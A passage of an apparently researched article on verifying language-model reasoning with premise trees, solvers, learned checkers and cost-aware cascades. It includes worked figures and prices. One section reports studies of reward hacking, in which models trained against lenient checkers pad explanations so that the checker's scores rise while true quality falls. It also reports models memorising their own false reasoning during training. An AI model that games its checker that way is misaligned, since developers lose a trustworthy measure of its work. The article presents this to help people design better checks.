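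Nananukul and colleagues tested six models on questions about contracts, US tax law, clinical trials and the game Dungeons & Dragons. On average, accuracy was 4.4 points higher with the logic program than with the best ordinary prompting method. Weaker models gained the most. Mistral 7B's accuracy on contracts rose from 45.2% to 53.4%, while DeepSeek R1's went from 70.1% to 70.2%. On tax questions, o3-mini did better with a few worked examples in its prompt (72.4%) than with the logic program (69.7%).

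The method helped least with exceptions. Compared with the strongest alternative, the largest gain on any set of questions was 13.2 points for if-then claims, 10.2 for negated claims and 5.5 for claims with exceptions. On contracts, accuracy on claims with exceptions fell by 0.8 points. These claims also typically stated the exception, in the form "[rule] unless [exception]", whereas a tree that has left out an exception contains no sign of it.

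A solver can't detect the omission either, because it works only with the formulas it receives, just as it couldn't detect that a translation had dropped "full-time". A better test is to search the source of each rule in the tree for words such as "unless", "except" and "does not apply", and to ask what fact about this case would defeat the rule. The checker can then add "no exception applies to Dana" as a leaf. One page of the handbook isn't enough to support that leaf, because its source must cover all the exceptions.

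### The model agrees with itself, but no source does

Suppose a model writes the premise "The company counts 30 hours a week as full time", gives it a confidence score of 0.95, and rejects the opposite statement. These results are consistent, but they could all come from the same error in what the model has learned.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes one way models acquire such errors. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer. If a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona, training reinforces the false statement along with the right answer.

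They trained six open models on questions about stories and general knowledge, and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and gave it to saved versions of the model from before and after it trained on that statement. Their score for a false statement h is

m(h) = average recall of h afterward − recall of h just before,

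where recall means choosing the false statement from the options. It rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For comparison, it rose by only 0.17 points for false statements the models had made about questions outside the training set.

On the general-knowledge questions, models memorized false statements they had retracted about as strongly as the others, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. The chance that a model abstained on a rewarded false statement also fell by 7.23% on average.

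The effect is modest, and choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal also didn't test models as checkers. But their results give a reason to doubt a check in which one model writes the premises and then scores them without outside sources. The model's score isn't independent evidence if training has made the model more likely to repeat the error.

An ordinary accuracy test can miss a model's tendency to accept its own false statements. Suppose 10% of a model's premises are false, and the model accepts 20% of the false statements in a general test set. Its developers might expect 2% of its premises to be both false and accepted. If it accepts 60% of its own false statements, the actual figure is 6%. The test set should therefore include false premises that the model wrote itself.

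The remedy is to compare each leaf with the relevant passage of a source outside the model, and to leave the leaf "unverified" if there is no such passage. A second model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

### Changing a premise doesn't change the answer

Suppose someone edits the question so that Dana has 9 months of service instead of 14, and the model still answers that Dana qualifies. The original answer cited the 14 months, but the model apparently didn't use them.

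*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) turns this into a systematic test. It uses 50 artificial logic problems with invented words, where each step's premises are known. The program replaces a word in a premise with a new one, runs GPT-4o again, and compares each step's conclusion with the original. It also rewords the premise without changing its meaning. If a step changes after the replacement but not after the rewording, the step is counted as depending on that premise.

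Take these two premises and the step that follows from them:

- Alex is a wumpus.
- Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- Therefore, Alex is a tumpus.

If the program replaces "tumpus" with "glumpus", the conclusion should become "Alex is a glumpus". A model that still writes "tumpus" isn't using the second premise.

Suppose the program tests the first premise by replacing "wumpus" with "zumpus". In the main version of the test, it makes the replacement in every premise so that the argument stays valid. Alex is now a zumpus and every zumpus is a tumpus, so the correct conclusion is still "Alex is a tumpus". The program therefore reports that the step doesn't depend on the first premise, even if the model used it correctly.

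Because of this blind spot, the paper's most striking figure doesn't show that GPT-4o reasoned badly. Nakamura reports that 66% of the problems GPT-4o solved correctly had at least one step that didn't respond to a premise it needed, and calls this a "right answer, wrong reasoning" signal. But all 33 of these problems involved premises like "Alex is a wumpus", where a model that reasons perfectly could get the same result.

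The test did better with premises that determine a step's conclusion, finding all 150 of those links with a precision of 79%. Over all premises, its F1 was 80.6%, only slightly above the 78.7% from comparing the steps' wording. Most false alarms came from random variation between runs, so repeating each run should reduce them.

Nakamura also corrected two mistakes in an earlier version. The program had sometimes added several invented prefixes to the same word, which broke the argument, and it had matched the model's steps to the known proof by their numbers instead of by their conclusions. After the corrections, F1 rose from 78.3% to 80.6%, and the "wrong reasoning" figure rose from 28% to 66%. The results no longer showed that the test did worse on longer arguments, or that a Claude model handled the altered problems by reasoning about the alteration.

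In a real case, a checker can avoid the blind spot by making edits that should change the answer, such as cutting Dana's service to 9 months. If the answer stays the same, the written argument doesn't describe what the model is doing.

A premise tree can justify an answer without explaining the model's behavior. If the premises about Dana are true and entail the answer, they are good reasons to accept it, even if the model settled on the answer some other way and wrote the premises afterward. But they don't show how the model reached this answer or whether it will get the next employee's case right.

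### The checker's scores rise, but the reasoning doesn't improve

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts as rewards in training. A good reason to do so is that rewarding only final answers can leave the reasoning very poor. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, translated models' reasoning into formal logic and found that a solver disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers. Some of those steps may have been mistranslated, but other work supports the same conclusion.

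Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on logic problems with two different rewards. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model got 91.3% of hard problems right, but gpt-oss-120b judged that only 22.0% of its solutions were both correct and soundly reasoned. The other reward gave 1 point for a correct answer if a formal prover verified every step, and 0.3 if any step failed. With that reward, 93.0% of answers were correct, and 76.1% of solutions were both correct and soundly reasoned.

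Formal checks can improve reasoning a great deal, but nearly a fifth of the correct answers still had unsound reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that even a full reward doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the formulas may not cover everything the model wrote. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that training on solver feedback produced formal programs that were better grounded and less often empty of content.

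A model can also satisfy a validity check with steps that achieve nothing. "Dana either works full time or doesn't" is valid but useless. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, use a solver to recognize such steps in logic puzzles. Let D be a puzzle's general rules, such as that each house has one owner, C its clues, and P the steps accepted so far. For a new step z:

- z is valid if D and C together are consistent and entail z.
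- z is tautological if D alone entails z.
- z is novel if it is valid, D and P together don't already entail it, and it doesn't just restate a clue.

The reward for the reasoning is 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency with the answer − 0.15 × contradictions, and correct answers earn more. The table shows how removing parts of this reward affected Qwen3-4B.

| | Full reward | No novelty reward | No novelty reward or contradiction penalty |
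|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 73.7% | 61.4% | 66.1% |
| Steps per solved puzzle | 22 | 35 | 35 |
| Valid steps in solved puzzles | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Steps per failed puzzle | 9 | 49 | 11 |
| Contradictions per 100 steps in failed puzzles | 0.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 |

Removing the novelty reward made solutions more than 50% longer and reduced the number of puzzles solved, but it hardly changed the share of valid steps in solved puzzles. Someone measuring only that share would have missed the problem.

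Cao and colleagues saw a different side effect when they required a formal check after every part of the reasoning. Their model would use the solver to prove that two numbers had a certain sum instead of just adding them. The model did better at math when they made the checks optional.

To show directly that training can exploit a checker, researchers need to know each explanation's true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where a program can calculate that quality. A small model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features. The program finds every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision, then scores the explanation by whether it cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

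They trained the model with several flawed checkers while the exact program scored the same explanations. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision. By the end of training, this checker gave the explanations an average of 0.940, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

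A premise tree has the same weakness if its checker tests only whether the premises entail the claim, since adding irrelevant premises can't make a valid step invalid. RDTE's separate scores for relevance and redundancy guard against this.

In ten further runs with different models and settings, the sufficiency checker always left the model worse off than the exact score did, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The difference was statistically clear in seven of the ten. Flawed checkers weren't always harmful. In a single run with a Claude Haiku model as the judge, the true score reached 0.865, about as high as with the exact program.

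Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict which checkers would cause trouble by testing them before training. They gave each checker pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time, while a checker that looked only at the final decision did so 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The researchers recommend running this test first, penalizing unnecessary reasons, and choosing a checker that is too strict over one that is too lenient.

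*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for that preference. If a checker accepts a bad step, the model builds on it, but if the checker rejects a good step, the model can try again. For some kinds of checker, however, allowing one more bad step can prevent any number of wrongful rejections. Balcan and colleagues also point out that a checker's verdicts change what the model writes next, so a checker that did well on the original model's reasoning may do worse on the trained model's.

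Rewards for verdicts that are hard to confirm need particular care. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that judges whether code is correct. A "correct" verdict can be confirmed only by running tests, so the model is also rewarded for calling a buggy program correct if the program passes them. A reward for finding "no missing premise" would have the same flaw. *SAT-RL* (2026) is more cautious. It scores the quality of the formulas as well as the answer, and it lets the model say that it doesn't know.

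A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that its own training curve measures success with the verifier, not necessarily progress on the original task. Developers need a separate check that plays no part in training, such as human review of a random sample.

| What the person sees | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
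|---|---|---|---|
| The premises are true, but the answer is wrong | The premises don't entail the claim | Look for a scenario where the premises are true and the claim is false | Add the missing premise and look for a source |
| A new fact overturns the answer | The tree omits an exception to a general rule | Search the rule's source for exceptions and ask what would defeat it | State which rule overrides which, and add "no exception applies" as a leaf |
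| The model agrees with itself, but no source does | The same error affects the premises and the check | Measure how often the model accepts its own false premises | Use outside sources, and otherwise leave the premise unverified |
| Changing a premise doesn't change the answer | The model didn't use the written premise | Make a change that should alter the answer, and repeat the run | Treat the tree as an argument for the answer, not a record of how the model reached it |
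| The checker's scores rise, but the reasoning doesn't improve | Training has taught the model to satisfy the checker | Compare the scores with a check that plays no part in training | Test the checker before training, and penalize padding and empty steps |

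## What a premise tree costs

Many of these remedies add work, since every extra leaf or repeated test is another call to a model. The cost depends mainly on the size of the tree. If each expanded statement rests on b premises and the checker expands d levels, the tree contains

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

statements, including the claim itself. Each statement above the bottom level needs one call to generate its premises and another to test whether they entail it. Each leaf needs a source check. The table assumes four premises per statement and a model that finds suitable premises on the first try.

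| Depth | Statements | Generation calls | Entailment tests | Leaf checks | Total calls | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 26 | 3 |
| 3 | 85 | 21 | 21 | 64 | 106 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,365 | 341 | 341 | 1,024 | 1,706 | 6 |

The last column is small because the branches don't depend on each other. A program can send all the calls for one level together, and it can test the steps in one level while it generates premises for the next. The depth-5 tree then takes six rounds, if the provider accepts over a thousand calls at once. Parallel calls shorten the wait but don't lower the bill, and they can raise it, because the program may pay for a whole level before it detects that the first branch has failed.

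### Pricing the Dana check

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). If each call reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, including any hidden reasoning, it costs 1.6 cents for input and 2 cents for output, or 3.6 cents in total.

The backward search for a proof that Dana qualifies would take 16 calls:

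| Type of call | What the checker does | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Source check | Compares the claim and seven premises with the handbook and the question | 8 |
| Generation | Proposes premises for the claim, for "Dana is a full-time employee with at least 12 months' service" and for "Dana works full time" | 3 |
| Entailment test | Tests three pairs of premises for the claim and one pair for each of the other two statements | 5 |

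The total is 58 cents, compared with 3.6 cents for a single-pass self-check. At the same price per call, the three trees in the first table would cost $0.94, $3.82 and $61.42.

The least certain assumption is the 500 output tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model takes 232 seconds to begin its answer at the highest reasoning setting and then writes 103 tokens per second. If it reasons at the same speed, it writes about 24,000 tokens before answering. That would cost 95 cents per call, or more than $15 for the Dana check.

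The check would also be slow. A checker that waits for each result before going deeper needs ten rounds for Dana: one source check for the claim, then one round each of generation, testing and source checks at each of three levels. At 232 seconds per round, that takes 39 minutes. With 500-token replies, the ten rounds take about 50 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for making the 16 calls one after another. Parallel calls save less time here than in the full trees because the Dana tree is narrow.

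Using a cheaper model would bring the Dana check down to 14 cents, at the median prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens that Artificial Analysis gives for comparable models. Caching, where the provider stores a prompt that several calls share, also saves money. Anthropic charges 10% or less of the normal input price for rereading cached text, and 2% for Fable 5.2. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens are the same in every call, caching cuts the cost from 58 cents to about 40, and output then makes up four fifths of it.

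In this example, the checker already has the handbook. If it has to search the web, each search adds a fee, which Anthropic listed at $10 per 1,000 searches in October 2025. The tokens usually cost more than this one-cent fee. The price list's example of a request with one search used about 6,000 output tokens, which would cost 24 cents with Fable 5.2. A logic solver uses no tokens, but a model still has to translate the sentences into logic, and requiring three translations, as AWS's service does by default, triples the translation cost.

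### What NELLIE spends on a search

NELLIE, the system that answers science questions from a store of facts, searches far more pairs of premises than the five in the Dana search. For each answer option, it looks for up to ten proofs with a depth of at most five and stops after 180 seconds, so a search may fail only because time ran out. A question with four options can take 12 minutes, or 3 minutes if the options run in parallel.

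Each time NELLIE expands a statement, three batched calls to its generator produce 120 candidate pairs of premises, and about 100 remain after NELLIE removes exact duplicates. If all 100 passed the filters, the first expansion would produce 200 premises, and expanding those would produce 40,000. Weir and colleagues say that NELLIE has to consider hundreds or thousands of pairs to find a proof that ends entirely in known facts. Entailer considers a couple of dozen at most, since it can stop at any statement the model believes.

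With so many candidates, testing costs more than generating. At Fable 5.2's prices, writing 100 pairs of 40 tokens each would cost 16 cents, but testing each pair in its own 3.6-cent call would cost $3.60. NELLIE uses small trained models for both jobs.

### Why searching costs more than checking

Checking a written proof with n steps takes n entailment tests and one source check per leaf. A search also has to find those steps among the alternatives. Suppose a proof has three steps, one below the other, and a search considers ten pairs of premises for each statement and expands one premise from each pair. It may have to test 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 pairs to find the three that work.

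The problem remains even if all the facts are available from the start. NELLIE's store of about 9,000 facts contains about 40 million pairs, any of which could be the first step of a proof. Each valid step then adds a statement that can be combined with the rest. By contrast, the average tree in EntailmentBank has 3.2 steps, so checking one takes about three entailment tests.

The assistant gave reasons for its answer about Dana. Checking them as written takes one entailment test and two source checks, which together cost about 11 cents, and a strict test would find the gap. The search costs five times as much, so it makes sense to ask a model for its reasons first and generate premises only where the reasons are missing or a step fails.

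### Doing fewer checks

If one false premise is enough to reject an argument, the checker can stop at the first one it finds. Suppose each of n leaves is false with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of checks is then

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p.

For 16 leaves and p = 0.1, this comes to about 8 checks. A sound argument still needs all 16, and a reader of a rejected argument learns of only one fault. The checker should begin with leaves that are easy to check or likely to fail, such as Dana's hours. It should stop early only if it finds a contradiction, because a premise with no source leaves the answer unsettled.

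Some checks don't need a model. For example, a program can confirm that 14 is more than 12. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats calls to the checker as the largest use of compute in reasoning. Its method first uses fixed rules to discard steps that break an explicit constraint, then concentrates the remaining calls where there are many possible next steps.

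NELLIE saves work during a search by pruning branches that can't beat its best proof. In a tree with four premises per statement and a depth of five, pruning one statement two levels below the claim removes 85 statements. Pruning also works if the checker multiplies scores. It doesn't work if the checker averages them or uses BTProp, because further premises can then raise a score.

NELLIE can't prune its search until it has found a proof to compare others against. So before expanding any candidate pair of premises, it checks whether both premises in any pair already match known facts.

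NELLIE also stores the output of every model call, so a premise that appears in two branches needs no new calls the second time. A company could do the same across questions. It could check the 12-month rule once and reuse the result for every employee until the handbook changes, but it would have to check each person's hours separately.

Expanding fewer statements saves the most work. If the checker expands only one of the four premises at each level, a depth-5 tree has 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 statements instead of 1,365. Hou and colleagues suggest selective expansion to reduce BTProp's running time, its main limitation. Their own version stops at depth 2, splits only the original statement into parts, and never expands a corrected version of a statement. It also gives each correction a confidence score of 1 without querying the model. They report that the extra time improved accuracy more than extra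 samples did for simpler methods.

Expanding only the statements the model is unsure about saves the most work, but like Entailer's rule, it can leave a confident guess unchecked. Expanding every statement that has no source avoids this but takes more work.

### Building the graph with a small model

Written reasoning takes less compute to check than a search, but newer models can write thousands of steps for one question. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) avoids calls to large models by linking the steps with a small entailment model that runs locally.

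The program starts a new step at words such as "So", "Actually" and "Wait". It compares each new step with recent steps on the same line of reasoning, earlier steps that support several others, and the last step of every other branch. It adds at most three entailment links and two contradiction links, and only where the entailment model's score is above 0.7. Language models sometimes repeat the same steps hundreds of times, so the program detects repeated sequences and reuses their links. Finally, a small neural network uses the graph and the content of the steps to predict whether the final answer is correct.

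The table compares LCoT-GV with LCoT2Tree, which needs a large model to build its tree, and with a classifier that uses only the length of the reasoning. The figures are averages across reasoning from two open models. Half of the answers in the dataset were correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

| | MATH | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (code) | MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
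| LCoT-GV | 70.3% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| LCoT2Tree | 79.2% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| Length only | 75.0% | 64.6% | 79.9% | 59.0% | 69.6% |

Jaulmes and Alam report an average of 74.7% for LCoT2Tree, but their figures for the four datasets average 75.6%, which cuts LCoT-GV's lead from 1.9 points to 1. LCoT-GV is clearly better on science and code. On math it does worse than using the length of the reasoning alone, which Jaulmes and Alam attribute to language models' weakness at mathematical inference.

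The method can be slow even though it avoids large models. Building a graph took up to 3 minutes on a V100, an older graphics processor. At that rate, the 8,000 graphs in the dataset would take up to 400 processor-hours, whereas generating the reasoning took 32 hours on newer processors. LCoT-GV also gives one verdict on the whole answer without showing which premise lacks support, so it is more useful for choosing which answers to check than for replacing the check.

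### Sending only doubtful answers to the expensive check

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study how to make that choice. A weak check, such as a model's confidence score, is cheap but unreliable. A strong check, such as review by an expert, is reliable but expensive. Let w be the weak score, and assume for now that it is calibrated. If a strong check costs 1, accepting a wrong answer costs A and rejecting a right one costs R, the expected costs are:

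- A(1 − w) for accepting the answer without a strong check
- R × w for rejecting it without a strong check
- 1 for running the strong check

The best policy picks the lowest of the three expected costs, which gives two cutoffs. With A = 20 and R = 5, it accepts answers that score above 0.95, rejects those below 0.20 and sends the rest to the strong check. To save money, the weak check's scores must be "sharp", meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. A weak check that gives every answer the average success rate is calibrated, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

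Real scores are rarely calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the cutoffs as answers come in. The user sets two targets: the share of wrong answers that the system may accept without a strong check, and the share of right answers that it may reject without one. If strong checks show that the system is accepting too many wrong answers, the upper cutoff rises. The system also sends a small random sample of the confident cases to the strong check, because mistakes among them would otherwise go undetected. Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within their targets plus a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate. This holds for any sequence of questions and any weak check, however poor. The guarantee covers the average over all answers, so the error rate on one type of question can still be high.

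In one test, GPT-4o mini solved small Sudoku puzzles one move at a time, and another language model scored each move.

| | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle | Weak checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong checks only | 44.2% | 5.32 | 0 |
| Both, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 | 5.19 |
| Both, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 | 5.18 |
| Weak checks only | 33.6% | 0 | 6.00 |

With 1% targets, the method used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It saves a smaller share of the money because the weak checks also cost something. If a weak check costs a tenth as much as a strong one, the total cost falls by 36%. If it costs more than about 47% as much, the method is more expensive than using strong checks alone.

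On the hardest problems in MATH, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks. The weak scores were less informative on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.88 on easier ones.

The strong checks in these experiments had access to the correct answers. A program compared each Sudoku move with the solution, and GPT-4o compared each math answer with the reference answer. A premise tree has no correct answer to compare with, and it can be wrong. If it serves as the strong check, the guarantee limits only how often the system disagrees with the tree.

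In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) tested the method with two very small models as weak checks, costing 10% and 20% as much as the strong check. The method exceeded its 20% target for accepting wrong answers on all four datasets. On MATH, it accepted 77% of wrong answers with the cheaper model and 58% with the other. Both models gave wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so their scores were weak evidence of correctness.

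Their own method learns which weak check to use as the questions change, and also uses how many of five sampled answers agree. It met both targets on every dataset. On MATH it accepted 16% of wrong answers and used an average of 0.31 strong checks per answer, compared with 0.37 and 0.34 for the single weak checks. The improvement may come partly from using the sampled answers, not only from learning which weak check to use.

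Extra checking can also make answers worse. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that further reasoning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and recommends that developers monitor how often this happens.

For the leave question, a company could run the 3.6-cent self-check on every answer and build a premise tree for the doubtful ones. If it built trees for a fifth of the answers, the average cost would be about 15 cents instead of 58. But the self-check might miss the Dana answer, because it sounds right and a model could give it a high score. The random sample would catch only a few such answers. A company concerned about this kind of mistake could build a tree for every decision about someone's leave, whatever its score, and use only the self-check for questions where an error matters less.

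## Compared with asking a model once

The most obvious advantage of a single-pass self-check is its lower price. The model also processes the whole answer at once, so it can detect that two parts conflict or that the answer doesn't address the question. A single pass has no tree-building stage that could distort the answer's claims, and a developer can switch to a better model without redesigning the check.

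Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, give some evidence for each of these. They looked for factual errors in reviewers' comments on scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it actually contains. On 6,466 comments about language-processing papers, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 49.3 (out of 100, where chance is 50) when it judged each comment separately without reasoning. When it judged all the comments in a review together, still without reasoning, its AUROC was 67.8, and the cost per comment fell by about 85%. The choice of model also mattered. With a little reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini scored 53.7 on separate comments and GPT-5.5 scored 61.2.

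PremiseCheck rewrites each reviewer comment as one to six premises, checks each premise against the paper, and gives the comment the score of its weakest premise. A single-pass check has no rewriting step, which can introduce errors. Three annotators traced a sample of PremiseCheck's errors and, on the language-processing papers, attributed 58% of the false alarms to premises that added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer said.

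### A verdict, reasoning first, or several samples

In the simplest self-check, the model immediately gives a verdict or a confidence score. In another version, it reasons before giving its verdict. With sampling, the model answers several times and the answers are checked for agreement, which takes more calls but doesn't require building a tree.

A model that answers the leave question immediately has little opportunity to detect that Dana's hours are missing. If it reasons first, it may write out the handbook's two rules and conclude that the answer depends on which one applies. Sampling 20 answers to the original question might produce a mixture of "yes" and "that depends on Dana's hours", which would be a warning that "yes" may be unreliable. But if all 20 answers assume that Dana works full time, their agreement is not evidence that the verdict is correct.

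SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, uses sampling to check individual statements. The model responds to the original prompt again several times, and a statement is more suspect if more of these responses are inconsistent with it. This is well suited to catching invented details, such as a date of birth, because guesses tend to vary between responses.

### BTProp against simpler checks

Hou and colleagues compared all these methods with BTProp, which combines confidence scores across a tree of related statements. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, which are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 first and Llama second. FELM-Science contains passages from answers about science, FactCheckGPT covers a range of subjects, and Wikibio contains sentences from machine-written biographies.

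| Method | FELM-Science | FactCheckGPT | Wikibio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 75.5 / 76.1 | 76.0 / 71.9 | 73.1 / 71.0 |
| Reasoning first, 20 samples combined | 56.3 / 61.6 | 66.5 / 72.5 | 71.3 / 72.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 77.4 / 77.8 | 74.9 / 72.5 | 82.6 / 77.0 |
| BTProp | 79.1 / 77.8 | 79.4 / 73.9 | 80.7 / 74.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, BTProp improves on the best earlier methods by 3% to 9%. Its AUROC lead over the best alternative on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT was smaller, between 0 and 3.4 points. Much of the reported improvement comes from a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when errors are rare. On FELM-Science with GPT-3.5, BTProp scored 52.3 on that measure and SelfCheckGPT scored 45.7. On the biographies, sampling beat BTProp with both models.

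Having the models reason before answering worked surprisingly badly, even with 20 samples. Hou and colleagues found that the models usually called the statement true. Newer models, which developers train to reason before answering, behave differently, so the table's poor results for reasoning are a bad guide to current models. In Song and colleagues' tests, medium reasoning raised GPT-5.5's AUROC from 49.3 to 63.2 on language-processing papers and from 63.7 to 67.8 on natural-science papers, but made almost no difference on machine-learning papers.

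### Which parts of the tree helped

BTProp can expand a statement by splitting it into parts, writing premises for or against it, or writing "corrected" versions of it. Hou and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on FELM-Science with one kind of expansion at a time.

| What BTProp generated | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one direct question) | 75.5 |
| Parts only | 67.9 |
| Premises only | 70.2 |
| Corrected versions only | 77.4 |
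| All three, chosen to suit the statement | 79.1 |

These results weaken the case for checking answers with premises, because splitting the statement and generating premises each did worse than asking about the statement directly. The only expansion that helped on its own was generating corrections, which is the one most like sampling. The model turns the key detail into a question, answers it five times, and rewrites the statement to fit each answer. On this dataset, corrections alone scored exactly the same as SelfCheckGPT.

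The experiment undermines the idea that writing out premises is enough to make a model's judgment more accurate. But it doesn't show that premises are useless. The full method did best, and it chooses an expansion to suit each statement, while the restricted versions had to use the same one throughout. The experiment also covers only premises that come from the model that scores them, and BTProp never compares these with a document.

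Hou and colleagues also plotted performance against running time for GPT-3.5 on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. As they increased the number of samples to 20, the simpler methods improved more and more slowly, then leveled off below BTProp, so more samples would probably not have let them match it on those two datasets. The plots don't cover the biographies, where sampling was simpler and more accurate.

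### Getting more from a single score

Newer work has improved the direct question itself. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, start from the fact that a model asked for a score has a probability for every possible score, although it prints only one. Their method uses the average of the possible scores, weighted by those probabilities:

score = Σ p(v) × v.

Suppose a model gives one solution a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge would give both a 5, but weighting each score by its probability gives 4.6 and 4.9, so the second solution ranks higher.

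Kwok and colleagues tried this on two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct. Over 100 runs, an ordinary judge using a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would bring the judge's correct choices to about 56. Choosing by the weighted score was correct 69 times with a five-point scale and 77 times with a twenty-point scale.

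The full method also repeats the scoring and averages over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored pairs of attempts. It ranked the successful attempt above the failed one 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% when 16 evaluations were averaged. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. The criteria resemble one level of a premise tree, but the model evaluates the whole attempt for each criterion.

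Better scoring helps when there are several attempts to choose from:

| | Average attempt | Attempt chosen by the method | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The method achieved 38% of the possible gain on the first benchmark and 25% on the second, using a judge much weaker than GPT-5.5. But it only ranks attempts against each other, so the top-ranked answer may still be wrong. A good ranking should put an answer about Dana that mentions the hours ahead of four that don't, but if all five make the same assumption, ranking them can't reveal it.

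### Checking backward and forward

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more structured check for mathematical solutions. Its backward check tests the final answer against the conditions in the problem, for instance by substituting it into the original equation. This is not backward chaining, because it doesn't search for premises. The forward check lists the solution's key claims in order and tests whether each follows from the problem and the claims already checked. This forward check is close to checking the steps of a premise tree.

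The forward and backward checks catch different errors. Suppose a problem asks for every number whose square is 9, and a model answers 3. The backward check passes, because 3² is 9. The forward check should catch the omission of −3. In a long solution, the forward check may miss a condition that the backward check would test by simple substitution.

BiVerify begins with the backward check and accepts a solution only when the same version has passed both checks. If either check fails, the model revises the solution or the plan for checking it. Both checks can use programs for algebra, equation solving and exact arithmetic.

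Zou and colleagues tested four models on 170 competition problems, running three of the models with extended thinking both off and on. The table compares BiVerify with the original solutions and with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and revises its own work. Self-Refine had the highest average of the existing methods they tested.

| Model | Original | Self-Refine | Backward only | Forward only | BiVerify |
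|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.1% | 50.6% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking | 88.8% | 83.5% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.8% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 69.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.9% | 39.4% | 29.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking | 50.6% | 60.6% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 41.2% |
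| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 37.6% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 45.9% |
| Average | 45.6% | 52.2% | 54.4% | 61.4% | 65.7% |

BiVerify corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 4% of the right ones wrong. On its own, the forward check did better on average than the backward check, and on GPT-5.4 mini without thinking it matched BiVerify. But when the two were combined, the backward check produced a net gain of 199 right answers among 1,190, compared with 40 for the forward check. That may be partly because the backward check always runs first.

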